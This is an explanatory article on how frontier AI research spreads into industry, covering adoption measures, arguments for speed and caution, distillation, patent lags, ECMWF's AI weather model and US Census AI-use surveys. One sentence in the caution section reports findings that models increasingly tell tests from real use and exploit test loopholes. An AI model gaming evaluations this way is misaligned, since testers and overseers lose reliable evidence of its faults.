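# Moving frontier AI research into industry: how fast it spreads, what governments do to speed it, and what speed means for safety

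## What does moving AI research into industry mean, and why is its speed disputed?

Technology transfer is the movement of research results from the people who found them to the people who use them in production. Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that research. The firms that might use the results are in other industries, such as manufacturing, law, construction, health care and farming. Many governments want the results to reach those firms sooner because they expect higher productivity. Researchers who study the risks of AI worry that millions of people may depend on a model before anyone knows much about its faults.

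### From a paper to the factory floor

Suppose a research group finds that a model that handles both pictures and text can spot a defect in a metal part after seeing five or six examples, where older inspection software needed thousands. The group publishes a paper with test scores, but no factory can use the result yet.

A software company then spends a year or two turning the result into a working product. It chooses cameras and lighting, gets the model to answer in a fraction of a second so it can keep up with the production line, and decides what the system should do when the model's confidence is low. A maker of brake parts buys the product and installs it on one of its twelve lines, where an inspector checks every rejected part. This is adoption, a firm's first use of a technology. Some years later, the system runs on all twelve lines and scraps parts without human review. The maker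 has moved most of its inspectors to other jobs and changed its casting process in response to the defect data. Other manufacturers have done much the same, and the technology is in wide and intensive use.

Both diffusion and intensity of use grew in those later years. Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms, and then across the tasks within each firm. Intensity of use is how much, and for how many tasks, a firm uses a technology it has adopted. A survey that only counts adopters records the brake maker the same way in its first month and its fifth year. The gap between adoption and intensity of use can be large. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, cites an early estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI and another that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

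Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, much as electricity did. They divide the process in nearly the same way, into invention, product development, early adoption and adaptation, and Narayanan's slides give a different measure for each stage. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, measure methods. Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a tool, measure products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track adaptation. Success on one measure is weak evidence of success on the next. For example, a model may pass the bar exam without being useful to lawyers, whose daily work is not answering exam questions. In a conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan called adaptation the slowest stage, since whole industries have to change and sometimes the law does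 too.

Making a product and adopting it are harder to separate than this suggests. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, complains that economists use "adopting", "using", "implementing" and "innovating with" AI interchangeably, and describes a case that fits none of these terms well. In 2025 the consultancy KPMG took an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone and applied it to 200,000 pages of KPMG's records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. The example comes from the World Economic Forum, and published cases like this tend to be successes. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant, but they don't have its records. Castellacci uses an older term, co-invention, for finding new uses for a technology that the firm did not develop. The brake maker would also have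 to do some of this, since only its own staff know which scratches matter.

The software company might pay to use a model that runs on the developer's computers, which lets the developer change it, restrict it or switch it off. Or the company might download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall. Either way, the developer can carry out pre-deployment testing, which checks a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before users get it. These general checks might show whether the model helps with hacking, but they will not show whether it misses hairline cracks in cast iron under factory lighting. The software company and the brake maker have to test for that themselves.

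### The argument for speed

The historical case for wanting AI in every factory owes most to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, author of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). It rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which is useful in most industries and prompts further inventions in each, as electricity did. Ding told a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) that diffusion is the spread of a technology among its users, who for a general-purpose technology are found in essentially every sector of the economy. Electric vehicles fail a simple test for such a technology that Ding gives in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*: advances in AI are changing the electric vehicle industry, but advances in electric vehicles are not changing AI.

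Ding argues that no country can monopolise all the inventions in a field as broad as electricity or computing, and that the economic gain comes from using the technology in many different production processes. On this account, the country that spreads the technology furthest through its economy gets the largest lift in productivity, which over decades decides economic rank. Ding contrasts this with the "leading sector" theory, in which a country rises by monopolising innovation in a few fast-growing industries. That theory favours spending on star inventors and cutting-edge laboratories, while Ding favours spending on education and training that give a great many engineers a working command of the technology.

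Japan is the strongest of Ding's cases. In the late twentieth century it led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and prominent commentators expected it to threaten American economic leadership, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Japanese productivity growth kept pace with that of the United States in the sectors that produced information technology but fell far behind in those that used it heavily. This difference supports Ding's argument better than the national totals do, because a general cause such as a banking crisis would not obviously harm the sectors that used computers without also harming those that made them. Ding also cites the Soviet Union, which could pioneer inventions but had no decentralised markets to spread them.

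Still, three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and Ding says only that weak diffusion explains the Japanese stall "in part". The argument also depends on AI behaving like earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, disputes that it will. Ding measures success by economic power, so the comparison does not account for accidents or misuse.

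Ministers have taken up this argument. On 8 June 2026 Liz Kendall, then the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told a summit in London that the countries which gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that adopt it "the broadest and the deepest", not just those that make the first discovery. *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026) then gives the government's goal as making Britain the fastest-adopting AI country in the G7. Ding's history does not quite support this move from breadth and depth to speed, because it shows that broad use benefits countries over decades, not that a country gains by having a given model three months sooner.

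At the same summit, Chancellor of the Exchequer Rachel Reeves said that "adoption is where the biggest gains lie" (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). She cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to UK productivity growth over the next decade. By November the British Chambers of Commerce had turned the idea into a slogan. Its *AI Adoption Superpower* (2026), a collection of essays with a foreword by the country's AI minister, opens with "Innovation creates possibility. Adoption creates prosperity." Kendall also argued that a pause would leave the technology to others, who would use it for their own interests and values.

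### The argument for caution

Some harms show up only at scale. Suppose the brake factory's inspection system passes one dangerously cracked part in every 200,000 it examines. A trial on 20,000 parts is too small to reliably reveal the fault, because there is about a nine in ten chance that no such part will turn up. The maker would then reasonably conclude that the system works. If fifty plants each run it on two million parts a year, about 500 cracked parts will go out on the road annually.

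Other harms arise only when many people use a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that risks may arise unpredictably when AI systems interact with one another and with the institutions around them. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

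Testing before release provides some of the missing evidence. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing is getting harder because models more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A shorter schedule would be a problem for testers who need more time for each model.

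David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. It is now called the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people could change its course cheaply, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know the harms, control is slow and costly. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes Collingridge's short version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

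Changing a technology late is costly because it has become entrenched, meaning that other things depend on it and must change too. After five years the brake maker has no spare inspectors, has sold its old gauges, and casts its parts to suit the system's data. Collingridge also blamed competition. Once rival firms or states are all pursuing the same approach, they put their effort into moving faster and stop looking at alternatives.

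Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, though people often cite it as if it were hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, the many writers who invoke it seldom engage with those remedies. Because prediction is so unreliable, Collingridge wanted decisions to be easy to reverse. He recommended small steps, several technical options kept open, low fixed costs, and scrutiny that continues after a technology has settled in. The costly mistakes in his case studies, which include nuclear power and the American space shuttle, involved long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never said how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could get a real say over it. Other critics find the division into "early" and "late" too crude, since much of the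 useful steering happens in between.

The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that societies have managed risks better when they understood how the harm comes about, even if the technology was new. They have done worse with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". A general-purpose model that can write software, give medical advice and imitate a colleague's voice is one of these harder cases, while a cracked brake part is an easier one because engineers have long known what a brake failure does.

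One view is that caution need not slow adoption. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe an American debate between a camp that lobbied for testing models before deployment and one that lobbied for rapid diffusion with little government intervention. They think the conflict is exaggerated, because adoption of the most powerful models will lag until users are confident that the technology is reliable and controllable. Kendall likewise called trust critical to adoption. This argument is persuasive for faults that hurt the buyer, since the brake maker will not keep a system that scraps good parts. It is much less persuasive for external harm, meaning damage to anyone other than the firm that decides to deploy, because the motorist with the cracked part had no say in the purchase.

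### Four meanings of "faster"

Much of the quarrel comes from using one word for four changes.

| What gets faster | In the brake factory's case | What it does to safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper to product | The software company builds its system in six months instead of two years | Leaves less time for reliability work, unless better tools speed that work up too |
| Release | The developer offers the underlying model three weeks after training ends instead of three months | Cuts into pre-deployment testing; with an open-weight model, nobody can undo a mistake |
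| Adoption by more firms | Fifty manufacturers install the system instead of five | Exposes more people to the same fault, though it also gives more chances to notice it |
| Deeper use in each firm | The system scraps parts and stops the line on its own | Leaves fewer people placed to catch an error, and makes going back expensive |

Ding's history supports adoption by more firms and deeper use, but it provides little evidence about earlier release, the main subject of the dispute over pre-deployment testing. A government could therefore ask developers for longer tests and also pay for small manufacturers to train their staff without contradicting itself. Collingridge's worry applies mainly to deeper use. A brake maker can adopt AI as early as it likes and still reverse the decision if it keeps two experienced inspectors and a set of old gauges.

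The four do affect one another, however. When uptake is slow, the months after release serve as a further trial, in which faults come to light while few people are exposed. If fifty plants install the system within weeks of its launch, any faults the developer's tests missed reach all of them at about the same time. How much testing a model needs before release therefore depends partly on how quickly firms will adopt it, which the developer can only guess.

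## How does a research result become an industrial tool, and how long does it take?

The software company in the brake factory example could get a model by paying for access or downloading the parameters. Research results also reach industry through start-ups, universities and consultants, when staff change jobs, and when developers train one model on another's answers. Some routes deliver a working model without teaching the buyer how to build one, while others provide know-how that somebody still has to turn into a product.

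### Paid access and open weights

The shortest route is for a laboratory to build its own result into a product, since no second organisation has to understand the research first. The laboratory keeps control of the model, and customers either subscribe to an app or pay by volume to send requests from their own software through a programming interface. They may be using a smaller, cheaper version of the model the researchers built. Frontier laboratories routinely make such versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). For a factory that needs an answer for every part on the line, the price of each answer decides whether the system is worth having.

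This route works poorly for unusual problems. A laboratory recovers its costs from fees, so it has more reason to improve a product for office work, which millions of people do, than one for inspecting castings. The buyer also depends on a supplier that can raise its prices or retire the version the buyer has tested.

A firm that uses an open-weight model gets the model itself and can adapt it. By the summer of 2025 Oversea-Chinese Banking, a large bank in Singapore, had built about 30 internal tools with such models, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. It used Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Alibaba's Qwen to help write code and a DeepSeek model to analyse market trends. The bank watches for new releases and switches when it prefers one. Firms that run models on their own machines can also keep sensitive information in-house.

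These models are free to download. According to the Hindustan Times article, developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them and earn nothing directly from them. Developers may hope to sell other services to the people the models attract, as Google does around its free Android system. Users still need engineers and computers, so a small manufacturer with neither gets little from a free model unless another company packages it.

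### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer collects questions, sends them to the stronger "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" model to answer the same way. The student picks up some of the teacher's skill, although its developer never sees the teacher's parameters.

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and about two months later researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. In their November paper, they selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Standard, includes this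 case and draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China, and that Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper to deploy in manufacturing.

Factories often need a model with only a few skills, and a small one costs less to run. Distillation is a good way to make such a model, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

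The student's developer pays at most for the teacher's answers, not for the research that the teacher's developer funded. Laboratories therefore distil their own models freely but object when rivals distil them. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

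A laboratory that can recognise such traffic can block much of it. In October 2026 Anthropic said that new defences had cut the data rivals harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. The same month, the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. This does not contradict Anthropic's claim, which concerned its own defences and not OpenAI's. Both accounts appear in The Indian Express article *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

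### People who change jobs

Much of what engineers know about making AI work in practice is never written down, such as which records to throw away or when to distrust a good test score. They take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. The new employer pays for it in salary, and the old employer loses it after paying for much of the learning. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure what the new employer gains.

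The researchers began with about 460 million job records for 2010 to 2023 from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. They counted anyone whose job title or description contained an AI keyword as an AI worker, which gave about 1.2 million people, or 0.2 percent of the total. They then traced these workers' moves into 3,502 listed American companies. Of these companies, 2,189 had hired AI workers from other firms, and those hires came from almost 16,000 employers.

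A company's "AI pool" in a given year is the average share of AI workers at the firms it had hired from in the previous five years, weighted by how many AI workers came from each. If a company hired three AI workers from a firm where 10 percent of the staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 2 percent did, its pool would be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2, or 8 percent.

The pool then became one term in a production function, an equation that relates a company's sales to its materials, capital and labour. The number of AI staff at the company is a separate term, so the pool's coefficient should capture the value of where the recruits had worked rather than how many AI workers the company has. The estimated coefficient was about 0.005, and because the equation uses logarithms, this means that doubling the pool is associated with roughly 0.35 percent more sales from the same inputs.

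This 0.5 percent contribution is small compared with the 2 to 3 percent that earlier research found for ordinary IT staff. Wang and colleagues respond that IT workers made up about 2 percent of the workforce and AI workers only a tenth of that, so the AI spillover is two to three times larger relative to the number of workers. This advantage may shrink as firms hire more AI workers, since a company's first few specialists could easily add more than its hundredth.

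Well-run companies might both sell more and attract recruits from AI-heavy firms, which would produce the same correlation without any spillover. To deal with this, the researchers used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor for a time. Enforcement affects who can move, but it should not otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. A separate check used the AI pools of the recruits' previous firms. Both methods gave a positive effect, but the estimates were larger than the original one, and the researchers relied only on their sign. The main equation also compares different companies within an industry rather than the same company before and after it hires, so hidden differences between companies could more easily affect the result.

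Where the recruits came from seemed to matter a great deal. Once the equation included measures of how the source firms were organised, the AI pool on its own was no longer statistically significant. The gains were associated with hiring from firms that did a lot of prototyping and controlled experiments, and above all from firms with flat hierarchies. Wang and colleagues think such firms produce generalists who have seen real users try their models.

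Their measure of flatness is questionable, though. It divides a firm's headcount by its number of job levels, which can't exceed twelve in their scheme. A firm with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with fifty employees and five levels scores 10. A high score may therefore mostly indicate a large employer, and the finding could simply mean that people from large firms bring more with them.

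### Start-ups, universities and consultants

In a start-up, investors pay to turn a research result into a product before any customer pays for it. DeepSeek began as the research unit of a hedge fund with $8 billion in assets. Once one company has shown that a method works, others know what to look for. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek previewed a model that it compared favourably with o1. Mint's *Don't look now, but China's AI is catching up fast* quotes Andrew Carr, a former fellow at OpenAI, as saying that DeepSeek's researchers had "figured it out within a few months".

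A buyer, however, could not easily check what DeepSeek and its competitors had achieved. The companies had not published papers on the new models, and there was no single agreed test. When The Wall Street Journal tried 15 problems from a mathematics contest, o1 reached the answers faster than the Chinese models. A start-up can also run out of money while cautious customers are deciding.

For a long time, industrial tools usually began as university research. *ResearchFlow*, a study of 3.5 million papers and 2 million patents in computer science, found that 89.8 percent of topics appeared first in academic publications. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes a study by the economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who found a similar path from universities to companies across the sciences. Researchers at universities and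 non-profit institutions wrote nearly 80 percent of the papers that patents cite directly, while the patents came largely from companies. Ahmadpoor and Jones's patent data end in 2015, so they are a poor guide to frontier AI, where a few companies now do most of the research.

When a company licenses a university patent, it pays for the right to use research that the public or a charity has often funded. The company may still need the inventors' help to make the invention work, and in joint projects both sides work on the problem together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pays suppliers for unusual equipment, and they learn by filling its orders. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019) put the delay between such orders and the suppliers' own innovations, measured by patents, at five to eight years, which is too long for a company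 that needs results next year.

Integrators are consultants and software firms that fit a model to a client's records, permissions and existing programs. They made good money installing older business software. Wang and colleagues argue that such software spread easily through manuals and consultants because installation followed standard steps, whereas AI has to fit each firm's data and ways of working. If so, integrators can reuse less of their work between clients, and their prices will fall more slowly. The system also has to be tested again whenever the developer updates the model or the client changes its data, which may be difficult after the integrator leaves because the people who understood the system may have gone.

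### What the measured lags mean

*Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (2025) tracked about 200,000 computer science papers from 1980 to 2022 into patents and into online repositories where programmers share code. On average, 7.1 percent of papers reached a patent and 11.6 percent reached a repository. For AI papers, the shares were 4 percent for patents and 18 percent for repositories. The study put the delay at 10 to 15 years for patents, and 5 years for repositories in computer vision and language processing.

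These figures include a correction for publication date, because without it recent transfer looks too quick. For a paper published in 2020, only lags of five years or less are visible by 2025. Suppose 100 papers are published each year, and ten of them get their first patent citation after three years and another ten after twelve. In 2025, a researcher would see all twenty first citations for the 2010 papers but only the ten early ones for the 2020 papers. The average lag among those thirty is six years, although the true average is seven and a half. The share of papers that reach a patent would appear to be 15 percent instead of 20.

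Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for this. In a related paper on fairness, privacy and similar topics, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, used a version of it called the Kaplan–Meier estimator. As Septiandri and colleagues set it out, the estimated share of papers still without a patent citation at age t is

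S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the number of papers that get their first citation at a given age, and nᵢ is the number that had none before that age and that the researchers could still observe. The formula multiplies the terms for every such age up to t. In the invented example there are two:

| Age of paper | Uncited papers still in view | First citations at that age | Share still uncited afterwards |
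| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 200 | 20 | 1 − 20/200 = 90% |
| 12 years | 90 | 10 | 90% × (1 − 10/90) = 80% |

The papers from 2020 drop out of the count after five years, so they no longer make the twelve-year figure too low. The method recovers the true share of 20 percent, half of which comes after a long wait.

The correction assumes that new papers will eventually follow the same pattern as old ones. Because the data stop in 2022, any estimate of what happens after a paper's first ten years must come from papers published by 2012, before most of the deep learning boom. If transfer has become faster since then, the estimate of 10 to 15 years will be slow to reflect it.

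Patents are also an unreliable measure of when AI comes into use. Applications typically take 18 to 36 months to enter public databases, according to *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (2026), so a study that dates transfer by the patent's publication date will overstate the lag. A patent may also appear well before any product exists, which leads a study to understate the lag. And a company can use a published method without patenting anything.

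Code is closer to use, though a repository might hold only the researchers' own demonstration. Septiandri and colleagues found an average of about one year from paper to repository, but more than five years for papers on fairness and accountability. The papers they studied all date from 2015 or later, and researchers have increasingly published code with their papers, which may explain much of the difference between this one-year average and the five years in the larger study.

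Ahmadpoor and Jones used a different method and got a shorter figure for patents, about six years. They linked nearly 5 million American patents to 32 million papers through citations and counted the steps between them. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1, a paper cited only by that paper is at distance 2, and so on. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80 percent connected to a later patent. Mathematics was the field least likely to have a direct link, but it had many indirect ones.

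The six-year figure is an average over direct links that had already formed, so it excludes papers that did not yet have one. Indirect links typically took up to 20 years. The 80 percent figure also probably overstates science's contribution, because a chain of four citations does not show that the first paper helped anyone invent anything.

Other evidence suggests that the lag is getting longer. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), a study of research on how people use computers, found a growing delay between papers and the patents that cite them. It compares this with a trend across science, where the average delay rose from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018. Part of that rise may only reflect the age of the literature, because a patent from 1990 could not cite a thirty-year-old paper in a field that was then ten years old.

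The spread of a technology after its invention takes far longer. *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) identified new technologies from phrases in patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors, then tracked where employers hired people to work with them. Of the most economically important technologies, 56 percent came from two places, Silicon Valley and the north-eastern seaboard of the United States. Hiring took around 50 years to disperse fully. The average skill level of new positions fell as hiring spread, but the most skilled jobs stayed near the technology's birthplace for decades. The study measured jobs, and use can spread sooner than hiring. For example, a brake maker in Ohio can subscribe to a Californian AI model long before any employer nearby advertises for people to build one.

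### New methods and upgrades

All these lags measure how long an idea takes to reach its first use. For the language models behind today's chatbots, this took about five years. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design these models use, in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In between, developers trained much larger transformers, taught them to follow instructions and put them into a form that people without technical training could use.

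An upgrade skips nearly all of this. Customers already have accounts and connected software, so the developer can replace the model in the existing product and reach all of them on release day. Business customers who use a programming interface can often stay on an older version for a while, but the developer eventually retires it. A firm that spent two years deciding whether to adopt a system may get its successor overnight, without deciding again.

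The customer's work changes more slowly. A brake maker whose inspectors check every rejected part will still check them right after an upgrade, even if the new model makes half as many mistakes. A ten-year lag to patents and a same-day upgrade can therefore both be accurate for AI, but neither measures how soon the new abilities will affect production.

### Weather forecasting, from paper to daily service

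The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services. Its main system, the IFS, uses the laws of physics to calculate future weather from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. A machine-learning model can start from the same analysis, but it predicts the next state using patterns it learned from decades of past weather. ECMWF's own AI system predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps.

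ECMWF and others had explored AI weather forecasting by 2018. *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System* (Chantry, 2026) dates the first competitive systems, from the researcher Ryan Keisler and from the chipmaker NVIDIA, to February 2022. Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed in November and Google DeepMind's GraphCast in December. An ECMWF presentation (2023) put the cost of a high-resolution forecast from IFS, its physics-based model, at about $90 and the cost of a Pangu-Weather forecast at less than one cent.

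Public money had paid for much of this. The companies trained their models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that ECMWF produces with EU funding. The same presentation estimated that the computing alone for ERA5 cost $7.4 million. The research then came back to ECMWF as published papers and open models.

In 2023 ECMWF studied Pangu-Weather's strengths and weaknesses and began running the outside models daily. It published their forecasts beside its own on its public charts and asked users for feedback, according to ECMWF's *How AI models are transforming weather forecasting*. This let forecasters look at the new models without relying on them. Member states approved more money and staff for machine learning that June, according to ECMWF's *European met services pool resources to intensify use of AI*.

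ECMWF was already building its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and released a first experimental version on 13 October 2023. After considering the designs in recent papers, the team chose the type of network that Keisler and GraphCast had used. The first version was coarse, with points about 111 kilometres apart, and did not yet predict rain. An update in early 2024 cut the spacing to 28 kilometres, as Florence Rabier, then ECMWF's director-general, wrote in *The pace is quickening*. By May 2024 AIFS was running four times a day beside the physics-based system, and *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) had checked its forecasts against direct observations as well as against the analysis.

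AIFS entered regular service on 25 February 2025, three years after the first competitive papers and sixteen months after its experimental launch, which gave users round-the-clock support. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent, and used about a thousand times less energy per forecast. ECMWF still kept its older system, the IFS, running. The IFS had a finer grid, with points 9 kilometres apart, and Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan acknowledged in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that AIFS still struggled with small-scale extreme events. A version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts, to show the range of possible weather, followed on 1 July 2025. By then companies were also using ideas from ECMWF, which notes that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind adopted the training method behind this version.

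Three years is quick, but weather forecasting had advantages that most industries lack. ECMWF had decades of consistent data, its own researchers, and users who already received its forecasts every day. It also finds out within days whether a forecast was right, whereas the brake maker may learn about a missed crack only when a brake fails.

The new system still depended on the old one while the two ran together. In 2026 ECMWF prepared an upgrade of the IFS that improved its forecasts. Before the switch, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry tested the AI models on two months of starting data from the upgraded system (*Farewell to the external AI models*, 2026). Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's model did about as well as before, but GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS did worse. The last three had a final stage of training on data from the existing IFS, which had made them more accurate but also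 more sensitive to changes in it.

ECMWF retrained AIFS on the old data plus five months of data from prototypes of the new IFS. This helped, but Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that errors in Arctic surface temperature were up to 30 percent larger than before when measured against the analysis. The increase was less evident when they compared the forecasts with observations.

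Users had several months to try test data, and ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) warned them that the changes could critically affect their processing software. Both upgraded systems went live for everyone on 12 May 2026. ECMWF stopped running the outside models at the same time, partly because they were out of date and partly because national weather services now had their own AI models. ECMWF's newest model, which forecasts up to six weeks ahead, has also started as an experiment, announced in its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) on 4 December.

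## How widely do firms use AI, and why do surveys disagree?

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25 percent of American firms with employees used AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by the health care consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In an August survey by the bank Goldman Sachs of small firms that had been through its business programme, 86 percent used AI. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, and most of it comes from differences in which firms were surveyed and what counted as use.

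### The Census Bureau's survey

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees, of every size. The Bureau splits them into six panels of about 200,000 and questions one panel every two weeks, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Each firm therefore reports every twelve weeks for a year, after which the Bureau draws a new sample. Because consecutive results come from different firms, small changes between them mean little. The national figure fell from 18.9 percent in late January 2026 to 17.5 percent two weeks later, and was back at 18.9 percent by early March.

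From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added a supplement with detailed questions about AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used the answers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November and January. Those firms employed 32 percent of all workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI.

About 117,000 firms answered, only around 10 percent of those the Bureau asked. Random error is small with so many replies, but the firms that answered may differ from those that didn't. Suppose 15 percent of firms use AI, and 12 percent of them reply, compared with 9.6 percent of other firms. The overall response rate would still be about 10 percent, but AI users would make up 18 percent of the replies. The bias could just as easily make the survey understate AI use. Statisticians can adjust for a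 firm's size and industry, which they know in advance, but not for its owner's interest in AI.

Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent of AI-using firms), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). This means only about 9 percent of all firms used AI for sales and marketing. Bonney and colleagues report that production, distribution and the sourcing of supplies were the least common uses. A brake maker that uses AI to write its brochures is therefore much more typical than one that uses it on its inspection line.

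In the supplement, workers used AI for some of their tasks in 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent of firms that used it in a business function. The two figures can differ because staff sometimes use a chatbot at a firm that has not adopted AI, and a firm can run an AI system that its workers never use. Writing or editing was by far the most common task for generative AI (85 percent), ahead of searching for information (50 percent) and analysing documents (47 percent). Two-thirds of firms using AI said that it only helped people with their tasks and did not take over any of those tasks.

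Use has grown steadily since then, with the national figure rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. In late July it stood at 21.8 percent, close to the 22 percent that firms had expected it to reach within six months of the supplement.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) averaged six surveys from the Bureau's data and found that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more workers used AI in October 2026. The share was lowest among firms with five to nine workers, at 21.1 percent, and slightly higher among those with fewer than five, at 23.3 percent. Industries differ even more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI in the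 spring, compared with about 14 percent of retailers.

### Two changes of wording

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". On 17 November it changed this to "in any of its business functions". The old wording was meant to exclude simple jobs such as drafting emails. A brake maker that used AI only in its sales office should have answered no in September and yes in December, even though its use of AI had not changed. The national share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10 percent under the old question to 17.3 percent under the new one.

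Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not reliably join the two series, because the jump varied greatly between industries and the national multiplier would change as firms found new uses. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, found that reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. This is probably because a law firm's product is largely text, so drafting with AI already counted as production, whereas using AI for a manufacturer's office work did not. Firms also never answered both questions in the same period. A government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, so some of the jump may be real growth during the gap.

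The wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October the Bureau has asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. The earlier examples in the question were broad categories such as machine learning and voice recognition, while the new ones include forecasting, pricing and computer vision for quality control, which might remind a manufacturer of a system it had forgotten to count.

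In the first results with the new wording, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has established that the new wording caused this increase. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share answering yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. Because the direction of change is unclear, the October figures should be treated as the start of a third series.

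### Counting firms or counting workers

Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 workers each. Ten percent of the small firms and 40 percent of the large ones use AI.

| | Firms | Workers | Firms using AI | Workers at those firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 90 | 450 | 9 | 45 |
| Large | 10 | 5,000 | 4 | 2,000 |
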